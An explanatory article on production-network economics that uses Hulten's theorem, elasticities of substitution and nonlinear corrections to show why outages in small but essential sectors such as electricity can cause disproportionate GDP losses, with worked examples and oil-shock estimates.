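# How attacks on small sectors can cause large economic losses: production networks and AI-enabled infrastructure attacks

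## How a sector's sales measure its weight in the economy

A production network is a set of sectors or firms that buy one another's output as inputs. A bakery buys flour, electricity, deliveries and card-payment services, and the mill that supplies the flour buys most of the same things. Economists study these networks to learn how trouble in one sector or firm spreads to others. In their survey *Production Networks*, Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi (2019) quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1941 gave the example of Pennsylvania coal mines whose closure stops New England's textile mills.

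Electricity, payments and transport make up a small share of a country's spending, but almost nothing else runs without them. To estimate what an attack on one of these sectors could cost, an analyst needs a rule that converts a loss in that sector into a loss for the whole economy. The simplest rule weights each sector by its sales.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, illustrate a problem with that rule by comparing the retail chain Walmart with the US electricity industry. Each has sales of roughly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP), so the rule implies that a given percentage shock to either one causes the same national loss. Intuitively, the shock to electricity should do more damage, because Walmart's customers could go to other shops, while a factory or hospital without power has few alternatives.

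Larry Summers (2013), a former US Treasury secretary, made a similar point in a speech in Washington. He imagined 80% of the electricity going off and economists explaining that, because electricity was only 4% of the economy, the loss could not be more than 3% (80% of 4%, rounded down). Everyone else would understand that without electricity "there wasn't really going to be much economy". *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2024) quotes the remark in its study of how shortages spread through supply chains. Summers was using a power failure as an analogy for the financial crisis of 2007–2008. He offered no estimate of his own, and he expected much of the lost output to be made up later. The economists in his example were applying a real theorem, which is correct for small losses.

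### GDP and the input-output table

GDP is the value of everything that final buyers, such as households, purchase in a year. It excludes intermediate inputs, the goods and services that firms buy and use up in making other things, because the price of the final product already includes their cost. GDP also equals the sum of wages and profits.

An input-output table records who buys what from whom. Each row lists one sector's sales to every buyer, and each column lists one buyer's purchases. The US table for 1997, which Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012) mapped in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, distinguishes 474 industries. An invented economy with three sectors and a GDP of $100 is enough to show the principle:

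| Seller | To power company | To factories | To shop chain | To households | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Factories | 0 | 0 | 3 | 95 | 98 |
| Shop chain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Workers (wages) | 4 | 95 | 1 | – | 100 |

Households spend $1 + $95 + $4 = $100, which is GDP, and earn the same amount in wages. A sector's sales share, or Domar weight (after the economist Evsey Domar), is its total sales divided by GDP. The power company and the shop chain each have a sales share of 4%, like electricity and Walmart, and the factories have a share of 98%. A payments company's sales are the fees it charges, which are a tiny fraction of the money it moves.

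### Production functions and substitution

A production function gives the output a firm or sector gets from any combination of labor and inputs. It usually takes the form y = A × F(labor, inputs), where F describes how labor and inputs are combined and A is productivity, or how much output a given bundle of them yields. If A falls by 10%, the same workers, machines and fuel produce 10% less.

The damage from losing an input depends on how easily firms can replace it with others, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the price of electricity rises by 1% relative to wages, the elasticity is the percentage by which firms cut the electricity they use per worker. At an elasticity of 0, firms use the same electricity per worker whatever it costs. At 1, electricity use per worker falls by the same percentage as the relative price rises, so firms keep spending the same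 fraction of their budget on electricity. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are called complements. When a complement becomes scarce, its price rises by a larger percentage than its use falls, so its share of spending goes up.

### An outage as a fall in productivity

In this framework, an outage is a temporary fall in productivity, A. The power company still has its staff, turbines and fuel contracts, but less electricity reaches customers. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) treats strikes the same way. For many purposes, it counts a firm whose workers strike for half the year as having half its usual productivity that year. An attack that stops a tenth of the power company's deliveries is therefore a 10% fall in its productivity while the outage lasts.

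The fall in a sector's productivity equals the fall in its supply only if its labor and other inputs stay fixed. Given time, a sector that has become less productive can hire more workers and recover some of its output. This is rarely possible during a blackout, because extra staff cannot replace a missing transformer, so the two falls are nearly equal.

The estimated loss can also depend on the period over which the outage is measured. One day without any electricity is a 100% loss over that day, or a loss of about 0.27% spread over the year. Under a strictly proportional rule, both figures give the same GDP loss: 4% of one day's GDP, or about 0.011% of a year's. If the GDP loss grows faster than the loss of electricity, averaging over a year makes a severe blackout look much less damaging than it is.

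### Hulten's theorem

The theorem behind the sales rule comes from Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*. Charles Hulten had no interest in blackouts. He wanted to know how much productivity growth in each industry adds to the growth of the whole economy, and he proved that a procedure Domar had proposed in 1961 gives the right answer. In the notation of Baqaee and Farhi, it reads:

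d log Y = λ₁ · d log A₁ + λ₂ · d log A₂ + … + λₙ · d log Aₙ

Here Y is real GDP, Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, and λᵢ is that producer's sales share. For small changes, "d log" is a percentage change. If a sector with a sales share of 4% becomes 1% less productive, GDP falls by 0.04%.

The reasoning rests on what prices mean in a competitive economy. Suppose the power company in the table becomes 1% less productive.

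1. Hold every worker and every input in place. The power company delivers 1% less, which at the old price is $0.04 of its $4 in sales.
2. Somebody must go without that $0.04 of electricity. Before the loss, each buyer purchased electricity up to the point where the last unit was worth its price. Anyone who valued it more would have bought more. Going without $0.04 of electricity therefore costs a buyer $0.04, and it does not matter which buyer it is, because all of them pay the same price.
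3. Now allow people to adjust. Workers might move to the power company, or factories might economize on electricity. Before the loss, though, the last worker in each sector was adding the same value as the last worker in any other, since otherwise a rival employer would have offered better pay. Shifting a few workers gains almost nothing. The gain is proportional to the square of the shock, and for a small shock it disappears beside the loss itself.
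4. What remains is the price times the missing quantity, or 1% of the sector's sales. Dividing by GDP gives 1% of its sales share.

The third step is the envelope theorem of calculus. At the top of a hill the ground is level, so a short step in any direction hardly changes the height, and an efficient economy is at the top of its hill. Gabaix gives the formal version. He imagines a planner who maximizes the well-being of households, W, subject to the condition that nobody uses more of any good than firms produce. The solution attaches a number to each good, equal to the gain in well-being from having one more unit of it, and in a competitive economy that number is the good's price. If each producer's productivity changes by a small fraction dπᵢ, well-being changes by

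dW = (sales of firm 1) · dπ₁ + (sales of firm 2) · dπ₂ + …

and, when W is measured in money, this is also the change in GDP.

In the three-sector economy, the $0.04 loss can occur in several ways. Households can use less electricity and lose $0.04 of consumption. Factories can use less and produce $0.04 less in goods, because a firm buys an input until the last dollar spent on it brings in just one dollar. Or the power company can maintain its output by hiring 1% more labor for $0.04 in wages, drawing workers from jobs where they produced $0.04 of goods. In each case, GDP falls from $100 to $99.96. A 1% fall in the shop chain's productivity also lowers GDP to $99.96, even though the factories use the power company's electricity and no other firm buys from the shop chain.

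Elliott and Jackson apply the same arithmetic to integrated circuits, a market of about $500 billion. A 5% fall in productivity makes circuits about 5% more expensive to produce, so in the long run the world loses about $25 billion. They apply Hulten's theorem only to the long run, and argue that the loss can be many times larger before buyers have time to adjust.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns small changes. Mathematically it is a statement about a slope at one point, and nothing in it marks where "small" ends.

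A sector's sales share is also the correct weight only if the economy is efficient. If a firm with market power charges far more than its costs, buyers value the last unit much more than the resources used to make it. Moving workers to that firm would then produce a real gain, so the argument that small reallocations barely change total output no longer holds. Taxes and pollution cause similar gaps between value and cost. A separate body of research covers these economies, where the sales share is no longer the correct weight.

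Hulten also assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. Baqaee and Farhi point out that this assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because a sector with diminishing returns, such as one that depends on a limited number of good dam sites, can be modeled as a constant-returns sector that uses an extra input in fixed supply.

The basic version of the theorem assumes that the economy's total labor and capital stay fixed. In practice, people work less and firms invest less when productivity falls. Gabaix allows for this by multiplying the theorem's result by a factor. He takes values of 1.5, 1.8 and 4.5 from three standard models and uses their average, 2.6. Those responses take months or years, so the multiplier suits recessions better than an outage of a few days. With the multiplier, GDP can move by more than the sales share alone implies, even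 when the shock is small.

The second step above assumes that the buyer who goes without valued the missing unit at about its price, and this is the condition that matters most for an outage. It holds in an ordinary market because buyers respond to higher prices by giving up the least valuable uses first. But a blackout cuts off every use in a district, from hospital ventilators and production lines to lamps in empty corridors. Buyers therefore lose the average value of the electricity they used, which is far above the price of the last unit.

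Gabaix shows that the theorem holds even if nobody can reallocate labor, capital or materials after the shock, while Elliott and Jackson treat it as a description of what happens after everyone has adjusted. The two accounts differ because they make different assumptions about who bears the shortage. In Gabaix's derivation, all firms keep their original inputs, so households absorb the entire loss by giving up the units they value least. In Elliott and Jackson's short run, the shortage reaches the firms that use the good as an input, and their output stops too. The second case is usually the realistic one for an attack on infrastructure.

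### Why sales shares add up to more than one

In the example, the sales shares of 4%, 98% and 4% add up to 106%. The extra 6% comes from intermediate sales, namely the $3 of electricity that factories buy and the $3 of goods that the shop chain buys to resell. Total sales always equal GDP plus intermediate sales.

This apparent double counting is necessary for the theorem. Hulten explained that when a sector becomes more efficient, part of its additional output goes to other sectors as inputs, which lets them produce more, and some of their extra output goes to further sectors. Losses spread the same way when productivity falls. If all three sectors in the example become 1% less productive, GDP falls by 1.06%, because the factories become less efficient and also receive less electricity, and the shop chain in turn receives fewer goods.

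Baqaee and Farhi call the sum of the sales shares the input-output multiplier. In a real economy it is much larger than 1.06, because firms buy so much from each other. Gabaix estimates that total sales in the United States are about twice output, so a 1% loss of productivity in every sector would lower GDP by about 2%. An attack that hits many sectors at once therefore does more than proportionate damage, even under the most favorable assumptions about substitution.

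### Why the network drops out, and when the rule is exact

The theorem implies that once economists know a sector's sales share, they need no other information about the production network to estimate the effect of a small shock to that sector. Baqaee and Farhi list the details that become irrelevant: the shape of the network, the elasticities of substitution, the returns to scale, and how easily workers and inputs can move. Many economists concluded that macroeconomists could ignore these details.

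The reason is that the sales share already counts both direct and indirect use. Of the power company's $4 in sales, $1 is electricity that households use directly. Another $2.91 reaches them through factory goods, and the last $0.09 passes through the factories and then the shop chain. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi show how to do this sum for an economy of any size. They start with a matrix whose entries give the fraction of one industry's costs that goes to another. The matrix captures direct suppliers, its square captures suppliers of suppliers, and higher powers go further back. Adding up all the powers gives the Leontief inverse, which measures how much each industry depends on every other, directly and indirectly. Weighting these dependencies by each industry's share of household spending gives the sales shares.

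For large shocks the details normally matter again, with one exception. Economists often use a production function with the Cobb–Douglas form, in which output is a product of inputs, each raised to a fixed power. For the factories in the example it would be:

output = A × (labor)^(95/98) × (electricity)^(3/98)

Each power is the share of the factories' budget that goes to that input. The elasticity of substitution is 1, so these shares stay the same however scarce electricity becomes. If households choose among goods in the same way, every sales share in the economy is constant.

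With Cobb–Douglas technology and preferences, each sector's sales share is fixed, so Hulten's theorem holds exactly for shocks of any size. The sales share is the slope of log GDP with respect to the log of the sector's productivity, and because that slope is constant, the relationship is a straight line. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi derive that log GDP equals the sum of each sector's log productivity times its sales share.

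The word "log" makes a difference here. Summers's imaginary economists multiplied 80% by 4%. With Cobb–Douglas production the correct calculation raises the remaining fraction of supply to the power of the sales share, 0.2^0.04, which is about 0.938. GDP falls by 6.2%, roughly twice the figure from simple multiplication. The table gives the loss of GDP for a sector with a sales share of 4%:

| Share of sector's productivity lost | Simple multiplication | Cobb–Douglas |
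|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 99% | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Both columns apply to Walmart just as they do to electricity, so the Cobb–Douglas assumption cannot settle the puzzle. It also implies that the factories in the example would still make 95% of their usual output if they kept all their workers but lost 80% of their electricity. That could be true if they had years to redesign their processes, but on the day of the outage it is plainly false for anything that runs on motors, pumps or computers. With an elasticity below 1, the sales share rises as supply falls, and each further loss of supply reduces output by more than the one before. Baqaee and Farhi base their correction for large shocks on this rise in the sales share.

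### Large firms and central suppliers

Two influential papers used the sales rule to argue that events in a single firm or industry can move a whole economy. Both were about recessions rather than attacks, and they disputed an older view that shocks to individual businesses cancel out because there are so many of them.

Gabaix argues that the good and bad years of individual firms don't average out, as the older view held, because firms are far from equal in size. If an economy had a million firms of equal size, and each firm's output varied independently by 12% a year, total output would vary by 12% divided by the square root of a million, or 0.012%. Actual GDP varies by about 1%. In the United States, the sales of the 100 largest firms average 29% of GDP, and when the biggest of them has a bad year, nothing of comparable size offsets it.

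"The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations" measures how concentrated sales are by squaring each firm's sales as a share of GDP, adding up the squares and taking the square root. For the United States in 2008, the result is 5.3%. Multiplying it by 12%, the typical yearly variation in a large firm's productivity, gives a variation in the whole economy's productivity of 0.63% a year. Multiplying that by 2.6 to account for changes in labor and capital gives a variation in GDP of 1.7%, about the size of a normal business cycle.

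Gabaix then tested for this effect by taking the 100 largest firms each year, measuring how far each one's growth in sales per worker differed from the average, and weighting the differences by sales share. This index accounts for about a third of the year-to-year variation in US growth. One of his cases, a strike that closed Ford for 64 days in 1967, resembles an outage. Ford's sales per worker fell by 14.9% that year relative to comparable firms, which he estimates reduced GDP by about 0.23%.

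Gabaix calls this evidence tentative, with good reason. If the largest firms react more strongly than others to a general slump, some of their apparent influence on the economy is actually the slump's effect on them, and subtracting an average removes only part of that effect. His data also count firms' worldwide sales, including what their foreign plants sell. The evidence is further limited for infrastructure because he excluded oil and energy companies, whose sales mostly follow world prices, and left financial firms out of his main sample. The finding that large firms matter therefore rests on carmakers, retailers and technology companies. Sales shares also change over time, and the match between Walmart and electricity is approximate. Gabaix puts Walmart's sales at 2.2% of GDP in 2001, well below the 4% that Baqaee and Farhi use.

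Acemoglu and colleagues explain a sector's large weight by its position among suppliers. Their extreme case is a star, in which one sector is the only supplier of inputs to all the others. If labor makes up half of every sector's costs, the central sector's weight in GDP stays at about one half however finely the rest of the economy is divided. Its shocks therefore never average out, as they would if every sector relied equally on every other.

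The American economy looks more like the star. In the map of 474 industries, a small number of sectors supply a disproportionate share of the inputs that other sectors use. If shocks averaged out in the standard way, dividing an economy into 474 sectors would reduce its overall variation by a factor of about 22, the square root of 474. The estimated pattern of links implies a much slower decline, with a reduction of only about 2.5 times. The comparison is rough, because the result behind the 2.5 figure describes what happens as the divisions become ever finer and leaves out constant factors.

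Indirect links account for much of this. Two economies can have the same number of large suppliers, each with the same number of customers, yet one can fluctuate more because its large suppliers all depend on a single firm further up the chain. For example, in November 2008 Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, asked the US Senate for emergency aid for his competitors, General Motors and Chrysler. He argued that the three carmakers shared so many suppliers and dealers that the collapse of either rival would disrupt Ford's factories within days or even hours.

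In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a sector's central position matters only because it raises the sector's sales. They prove that each sector's weight in GDP, including all direct and indirect links, equals its share of total sales. This result depends on their assumption of Cobb–Douglas production, under which a sector's weight stays the same however much of its output is lost. Equal shocks to a power industry and a retailer with the same sales would therefore do equal damage in the model, even though the power industry is at the center of the star and the retailer is at its edge.

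## When inputs cannot replace one another

Baqaee and Farhi drop the Cobb–Douglas assumption and calculate the losses from a shock at other elasticities of substitution. Hulten's theorem still holds for small shocks, but it is a mistake to extrapolate from them to large ones. An analyst who multiplies a sector's normal-year sales share by an 80% loss of supply is using a share that the loss itself would change.

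### Why a scarce input's sales share rises

If a sector's sales share stays constant as its productivity falls, GDP falls along a straight line on a graph with log scales. If the share grows, the curve gets steeper as productivity falls.

How fast the share grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, θ. When an input becomes 1% scarcer relative to other inputs, its relative price rises by about 1/θ percent. At θ = 0.2, the price rises by 5% while the quantity falls by 1%, so spending on the input rises by about 4%. At θ = 2, the price rises by only half a percent, and spending falls. Walmart's weight in the economy would shrink if it closed half its shops and its customers went to other chains.

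The same mechanism works slowly over decades. Industries with slow productivity growth become relatively expensive and take a growing share of spending, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that US productivity grew by 68% between 1948 and 2014, and that it would have grown by about 87% if every industry had kept its 1948 sales share. Part of that gap may instead come from households wanting different things as they get richer, which also changes sales shares.

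### The second-order formula

Baqaee and Farhi's correction adds one term to Hulten's theorem. For a shock to a single producer i, with Y measured relative to its normal level, the formula is

log Y ≈ λᵢ · log Aᵢ + ½ · cᵢ · (log Aᵢ)²

where

cᵢ = (λᵢ/ξ) · Σ λⱼ · (1 − 1/ρⱼᵢ) + λᵢ · (d log ξ / d log Aᵢ)

and the sum runs over every producer j other than i. The letter c stands for curvature, the rate at which producer i's sales share changes with its productivity. A negative value means that the share rises when productivity falls. Because (log Aᵢ)² is positive for gains and losses alike, a negative c makes losses larger and gains smaller than the sales rule predicts.

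The first part of the curvature depends on ρⱼᵢ, the elasticity of substitution between i and j for the economy as a whole. If i's productivity falls by 1%, its sales relative to j's change by about (1/ρⱼᵢ − 1) percent once prices and purchases have responded, so i's relative sales rise when ρⱼᵢ is below 1. This elasticity combines the substitution choices of all firms and households, the links between them, and how easily workers change jobs. Each ρⱼᵢ counts in proportion to j's sales share, and dividing by ξ, the sum of all sales shares, turns those shares into fractions of total sales.

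The second part covers changes in ξ. If lower productivity makes firms spend more on one another's output relative to GDP, all sales shares can rise together. In the simplest case, an economy with one good that is also an input to its own production, a 1% fall in productivity raises ξ by (ξ − 1)(1 − θ) percent. With ξ = 2, roughly Gabaix's estimate for the United States, and θ = 0.5, ξ rises by 0.5%.

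In a Cobb–Douglas economy every ρⱼᵢ equals 1 and ξ is constant, so both parts are zero.

### A worked example

Suppose every producer uses electricity, electricity sales are 4% of GDP, and nothing can bring in more supply while an outage lasts. Let A be the fraction of normal supply that remains and Y the fraction of normal GDP. All other inputs stay at their normal level. Then

Y = (0.96 + 0.04 · A^((θ−1)/θ))^(θ/(θ−1))

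At θ = 1 the formula has no direct value, but it approaches Y = A^0.04, the Cobb–Douglas case. For an 80% loss of supply and θ = 0.5, the arithmetic goes as follows. Both powers equal −1, and 0.2 to the power −1 is 5. Multiplying by 0.04 gives 0.2, adding 0.96 gives 1.16, and 1/1.16 is 0.862. GDP falls by 13.8%. The same steps give the other losses:

| Supply lost | θ = 1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.2 | Limit as θ nears 0 |
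|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.42% | 0.44% | 0.52% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 11.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 6.2% | 13.8% | 55.7% | 80% |

When the electricity supply falls by 10%, the loss of GDP is nearly the same for any elasticity of substitution θ between 0.2 and 1, so an economist who had seen only small shortages could not easily tell which value applied. When the supply falls by 80%, the loss of GDP is nine times as large at θ = 0.2 as at θ = 1. When θ = 0, producers need electricity in a fixed proportion to all other inputs, and GDP falls by the same percentage as the electricity supply.

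At θ = 0.2, halving the supply of electricity multiplies its price relative to other inputs by 32 (2^5). Buyers get half the quantity, so their spending on electricity rises 16-fold relative to their spending on other inputs. The ratio of electricity spending to all other spending goes from 4:96 to 64:96, which makes electricity's share 40%. The calculated price measures what users would pay for the last available unit. In an actual blackout no one is charged that price, because tariffs stay fixed and the supply stops.

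The second-order formula captures only the start of this rise. In the example ξ is 1 and stays there, so the curvature is 0.04 × 0.96 × (1 − 1/θ), or −0.154 at θ = 0.2. The table compares the sales rule (in its Cobb–Douglas form), the second-order formula and the exact answer at that elasticity:

| Supply lost | Sales share afterwards | Sales rule | Second-order formula | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
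| 10% | 6% | 0.42% | 0.51% | 0.52% |
| 50% | 40% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 11.1% |
| 80% | 96% | 6.2% | 23.1% | 55.7% |

The formula is very accurate for a 10% loss but misses more than half the damage from an 80% loss. It assumes the sales share rises at a constant rate, but the true share rises slowly at first and then steeply. The formula can also overstate the damage. At θ = 0.02, it gives a 92% fall in GDP for an 80% loss, but the exact fall is 79%. Adding a third or fourth term does not fix the formula, because beyond a certain shock size each extra term makes the approximation worse, as Dew-Becker (2023) points out in *Tail Risk in Production Networks*.

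Hulten's theorem holds at every point as the loss grows. Dividing the 50% loss into many tiny steps, and weighting each by the sales share at that step, gives exactly 11.1%. The sales rule is inaccurate because it applies the first step's weight of 4% to every step.

The example also shows that using an annual average can greatly understate the loss. At θ = 0.2, an 80% loss of supply lasting one day reduces that day's GDP by 55.7%, or the year's GDP by about 0.15%. Averaged over the year, the same outage is a 0.22% loss of supply, and the formula then gives a GDP loss of about 0.009%, which is about 17 times too small.

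### Why it matters whether workers can move

The worked example holds the supply of electricity fixed. Baqaee and Farhi compare this case with one in which electricity companies make power from labor alone and can hire as many workers as they want. When every producer uses electricity, the curvature in the two cases is

workers can move: c = λ(1 − λ)(θ − 1)

supply is fixed: c = λ(1 − λ)(1 − 1/θ)

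where λ is electricity's sales share. With λ at 4% and θ at 0.2, the first formula gives −0.031 and the second −0.154, which is five times as large. The ratio is always 1/θ, so mobility makes no difference in a Cobb–Douglas economy and a very great one when inputs are strong complements.

When workers can move between industries, the rising price of electricity lets power companies outbid other employers, and the extra staff make up part of the lost output. Suppose the electricity industry's productivity falls by 80% at θ = 0.2. Its workforce grows from 4% of all workers to about 13%, electricity output falls by only about a third, and GDP falls by 11.7%, compared with 55.7% if workers cannot move. Even as θ approaches 0, the GDP loss cannot exceed 13.8%. Complementary inputs therefore produce a disaster only if the damaged sector also cannot draw in resources.

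The danger is also much smaller when only some workers can change industries. In another of the paper's examples, part of each producer's labor can work in any industry and the rest cannot move. If half can move, the curvature at θ = 0.2 is a third of what it is when none can. But extra staff are of little use in a blackout, so the fixed-supply formula is the better guide to an attack on the grid.

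The curvature also depends on how many producers use electricity. If some goods need none, households can buy more of those, so their willingness to switch between goods matters. With a consumer elasticity of 0.9, θ = 0.2, fixed supply and electricity's sales share held at 4%, the curvature shrinks from −0.154 when every producer uses electricity to about −0.045 when only a tenth do.

### Losses that approach the whole supply

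Approximations around the starting point fail for very large shocks, so Dew-Becker studies the economy as a shock grows without limit. The curve of log GDP then becomes a straight line again, with a new slope. That slope depends on which producers use the input, regardless of how much they spend on it, and on whether buyers' elasticities are above or below 1. Large losses pass through producers with elasticities below 1 and stop at those with elasticities above 1. The exact elasticity affects only how soon the curve reaches the line.

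Dew-Becker applies this to the 2012 US input-output table, which covers 379 private industries. He counts one industry as a supplier of another if it receives at least 0.5% of the buyer's spending on materials, and assumes that all elasticities of substitution between materials are below 1. Electricity has the largest limiting effect. Its sales share is 3.1%, but in the limit each further 1% fall in its output lowers GDP by about 0.45%, 14 times what the sales share implies. Trucking is second, with a sales share of 2.0% and a limiting effect of 0.44%. Hospitals have the largest sales share, 6.2%, but a limiting effect of only 0.06%, because almost no other industry buys from them.

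These slopes have a maximum of about one half. In Dew-Becker's model, materials make up about half of costs and labor can substitute for them with an elasticity of 1, so no material can account for the whole economy. In the worked example, by contrast, electricity's share climbs to 96%. Which model is more realistic for a near-total blackout depends on how much people can do by hand, which neither model determines.

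In an illustration with 30 equal sectors, an elasticity of 0.1 and no movement of inputs, a shock of about 30% brings the slope close to its limit. If inputs can move freely, the shock must be far larger. Dew-Becker gives electricity as the standard case of the faster approach to the limit, since it has no close substitute and a blackout leaves no time to shift resources.

Legal services rank third because every industry buys them. Dew-Becker defends this ranking on the ground that business depends on enforceable contracts, which is persuasive over a period of years. But the model does not account for how long firms can go without a service. This matters in a short attack, because firms need electricity every second but could postpone legal work for a month.

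### The calibration for 88 US industries

Baqaee and Farhi test how much this matters with a model of the US economy. It uses data on 88 industries from 1960 to 2005, leaves out government, and takes its spending shares from 1982. Households switch between the products of different industries with an elasticity of 0.9, and firms switch between labor and the total bundle of materials with an elasticity of 0.5. Within that bundle the elasticity is 0.001, so each industry combines its materials in almost fixed proportions. Baqaee and Farhi chose these values from published estimates, and used only three because nobody had estimated finer ones.

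They then drew 50,000 sets of random productivity shocks, giving each industry shocks as variable as its actual productivity growth. They ran the model with workers tied to their industries and again with workers free to move, at a horizon of one year and at one of four years, when shocks are about twice as large. The four-year results were:

| Version of the model | Average effect on output | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Variability of sales shares |
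|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers cannot move | −1.87% | −1.11 | 3.6 | 0.27 |
| Workers can move | −1.13% | −0.28 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Nearly Cobb–Douglas, workers cannot move | −0.57% | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| US data | – | – | – | 0.27 |

Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative when large falls outnumber equally large rises. Excess kurtosis is zero for the normal distribution and positive when extreme outcomes are more common. The shocks fed into the model were symmetric and had no unusual extremes, so the production network created the lopsided results. Severe recessions appeared without a severe shock to any single industry, because several moderate losses of complementary inputs can add up.

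The 0.57% loss in the nearly Cobb–Douglas version is a by-product of how the shocks enter the calculation. Subtracting it leaves an average loss of 1.30% that comes from complementary inputs when workers cannot move. At the one-year horizon, the corresponding loss is 0.23%. In the same model, ordinary fluctuations cost risk-averse households 0.05% at four years and 0.01% at one year. Economists used to treat this as the main cost of recessions.

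The last column is a check on the model's realism. The sales shares of US industries vary about as much as in the version with immobile workers, and more than in the other version. This supports the assumption that labor moves little over a few years. The evidence is indirect because the comparison attributes all changes in sales shares to productivity, when changes in demand also affect them. The model also includes only ordinary shocks, with no industry losing 80% of its output in a day, and it lets materials move freely between buyers. Baqaee and Farhi report that the nonlinearities grow when moving materials is costly.

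Oil and gas has a similar sales share to retail trade excluding cars, so Hulten's theorem gives the two similar weight. In the model, output responds almost linearly to retail shocks but falls more and more steeply as oil and gas loses productivity. A large productivity loss in oil and gas reduces output more than the same loss in any other industry. Nearly every industry uses oil and gas, so the low elasticities of substitution in production determine the effect on output, whereas a shortage of retailing falls mostly on households, whose elasticity of substitution is 0.9. Oil and gas producers also buy few materials from other industries, so redirecting materials to them does little to restore their output.

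A small loss of productivity in construction does more economic damage than the same loss in oil and gas, which is a smaller industry. When the losses are very large, the one in oil and gas does more damage. A ranking of sectors by the damage from a 5% outage can therefore be wrong for an 80% outage.

*Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) extends the argument to single companies. A firm that fails loses all its output, a shock far too large for a rule that applies to small shocks. In the paper's simulations, a firm's size is a rough guide to the damage its failure causes, but the errors for individual firms are large. The share of the damage that size doesn't capture grows as inputs become harder to replace.

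### What the 1970s oil shocks cost

The price of crude oil rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $11 in 1974, after the oil-exporting countries in OPEC cut supplies together, and peaked at $37 in 1980 after further cuts, the Iranian revolution and the start of the Iran–Iraq war. To estimate the cost, Baqaee and Farhi avoid choosing an elasticity altogether. They observe how the sales share changed and use the average of its values before and after the shock:

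log change in output ≈ ½ · (share before + share after) · log change in supply

Spending on crude oil was 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 and 7.6% in 1979, an average of 4.7% for the two years. Oil production between 1973 and 1980 fell 13% short of its long-run trend. Multiplying this shortfall by the 1972 share gives a loss of 0.23% of world output, and multiplying it by the average share gives 0.61%.

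Baqaee and Farhi concede that the 13% shortfall is open to dispute, but the amplification does not depend on it, because the average share is 2.6 times the original share whatever the shortfall. Averaging the two shares is more doubtful, because it assumes that the share rose at a steady rate. If the share rose slowly at first and then faster, as in the worked example, the same data imply an elasticity of about 0.08 and a loss of 0.53%.

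The other doubt is whether lost production caused the whole increase in the share from 1.8% to 7.6%. Kilian, Plante and Richter write in *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means for the global economy* that the 1979 price rise had more to do with fear of a major disruption than with missing oil, and they put the actual shortfall that year at only about 4% of world supply. If fear of future shortages raised the price, the formula overstates the damage from the supply cut. The lower figure of 0.23% is still too low if oil has few substitutes, so the true cost in this framework probably lies between the two estimates. Neither estimate includes the fall in investment and employment that follows a shock.

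After the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026, European Central Bank staff used a later Baqaee–Farhi model with 35 sectors and 38 countries to estimate the effect of a complete and lasting loss of Gulf energy exports. *Beyond energy prices* (Aguilar, Boeckelmann and Kornprobst, 2026) estimates that euro area production falls by up to 3% with low, short-run elasticities and by 0.4% with the higher elasticities that apply over longer periods. The shock is identical in both runs, so the sevenfold difference comes from the elasticities. South Korea, which gets over half of its energy imports from the Gulf, loses up to 11% in the low-elasticity run.

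Kilian and colleagues use a different kind of model, in which traders hold stocks of oil and react to the chance of a shortage. They estimate that removing 20% of world oil for a quarter cuts annualized growth in that quarter by 2.9 percentage points, and removing 10% cuts it by 1.6. Halving the shortfall removes slightly less than half of the loss. If losses accelerated as in the worked example, it would remove well over half. Oil stocks plausibly explain the difference, because they cushion users against the first weeks of a shortage. Electricity has very little equivalent storage.

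### Economies where the theorem fails for small shocks

In an inefficient economy, a sector's sales share can be the wrong weight for even a 1% shock. This problem is separate from nonlinearity, so a better approximation for large shocks does not fix it.

Baqaee and Farhi (2020), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, derive the weight that replaces the sales share when there are markups (prices above cost), taxes or limits on credit. For a small change in the productivity of producer k, they obtain

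d log Y / d log Aₖ = λ̃ₖ − Σ Λ̃_f · (d log Λ_f / d log Aₖ)

The first term, λ̃ₖ, is the cost-based sales share, which measures k's importance by its share of customers' costs instead of their revenue. The second term sums over the factors of production, such as different kinds of labor. Λ_f is the share of GDP paid to factor f, and Λ̃_f is its cost-based counterpart. This term measures the gain or loss from moving workers between firms that were too small and firms that were too large.

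Suppose every firm that buys electricity charges twice its costs. Electricity sales of 4% of GDP then make up 8% of those firms' costs. A 1% loss of electricity lowers GDP by 0.08%, twice what the sales share implies, because the markup makes electricity's share of sales smaller than its share of costs. This result doesn't depend on a large shock or misallocated workers. Baqaee and Farhi show that Hulten's theorem fails in the same way for a chain of producers where each resource has only one possible use.

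Uneven markups also affect the size of the loss. When inputs are complements, a producer that loses productivity attracts workers. If its markup is below average, as a price-regulated utility's might be, these workers leave higher-markup firms where their work was worth more, and the loss grows. In the paper's simplest example, the elasticity is 0.2, the producer sells at cost, and the average markup elsewhere is 25%. The producer's weight then rises from 4% to 4.8%, a small change compared with the ninefold difference that the elasticity made for an 80% loss.

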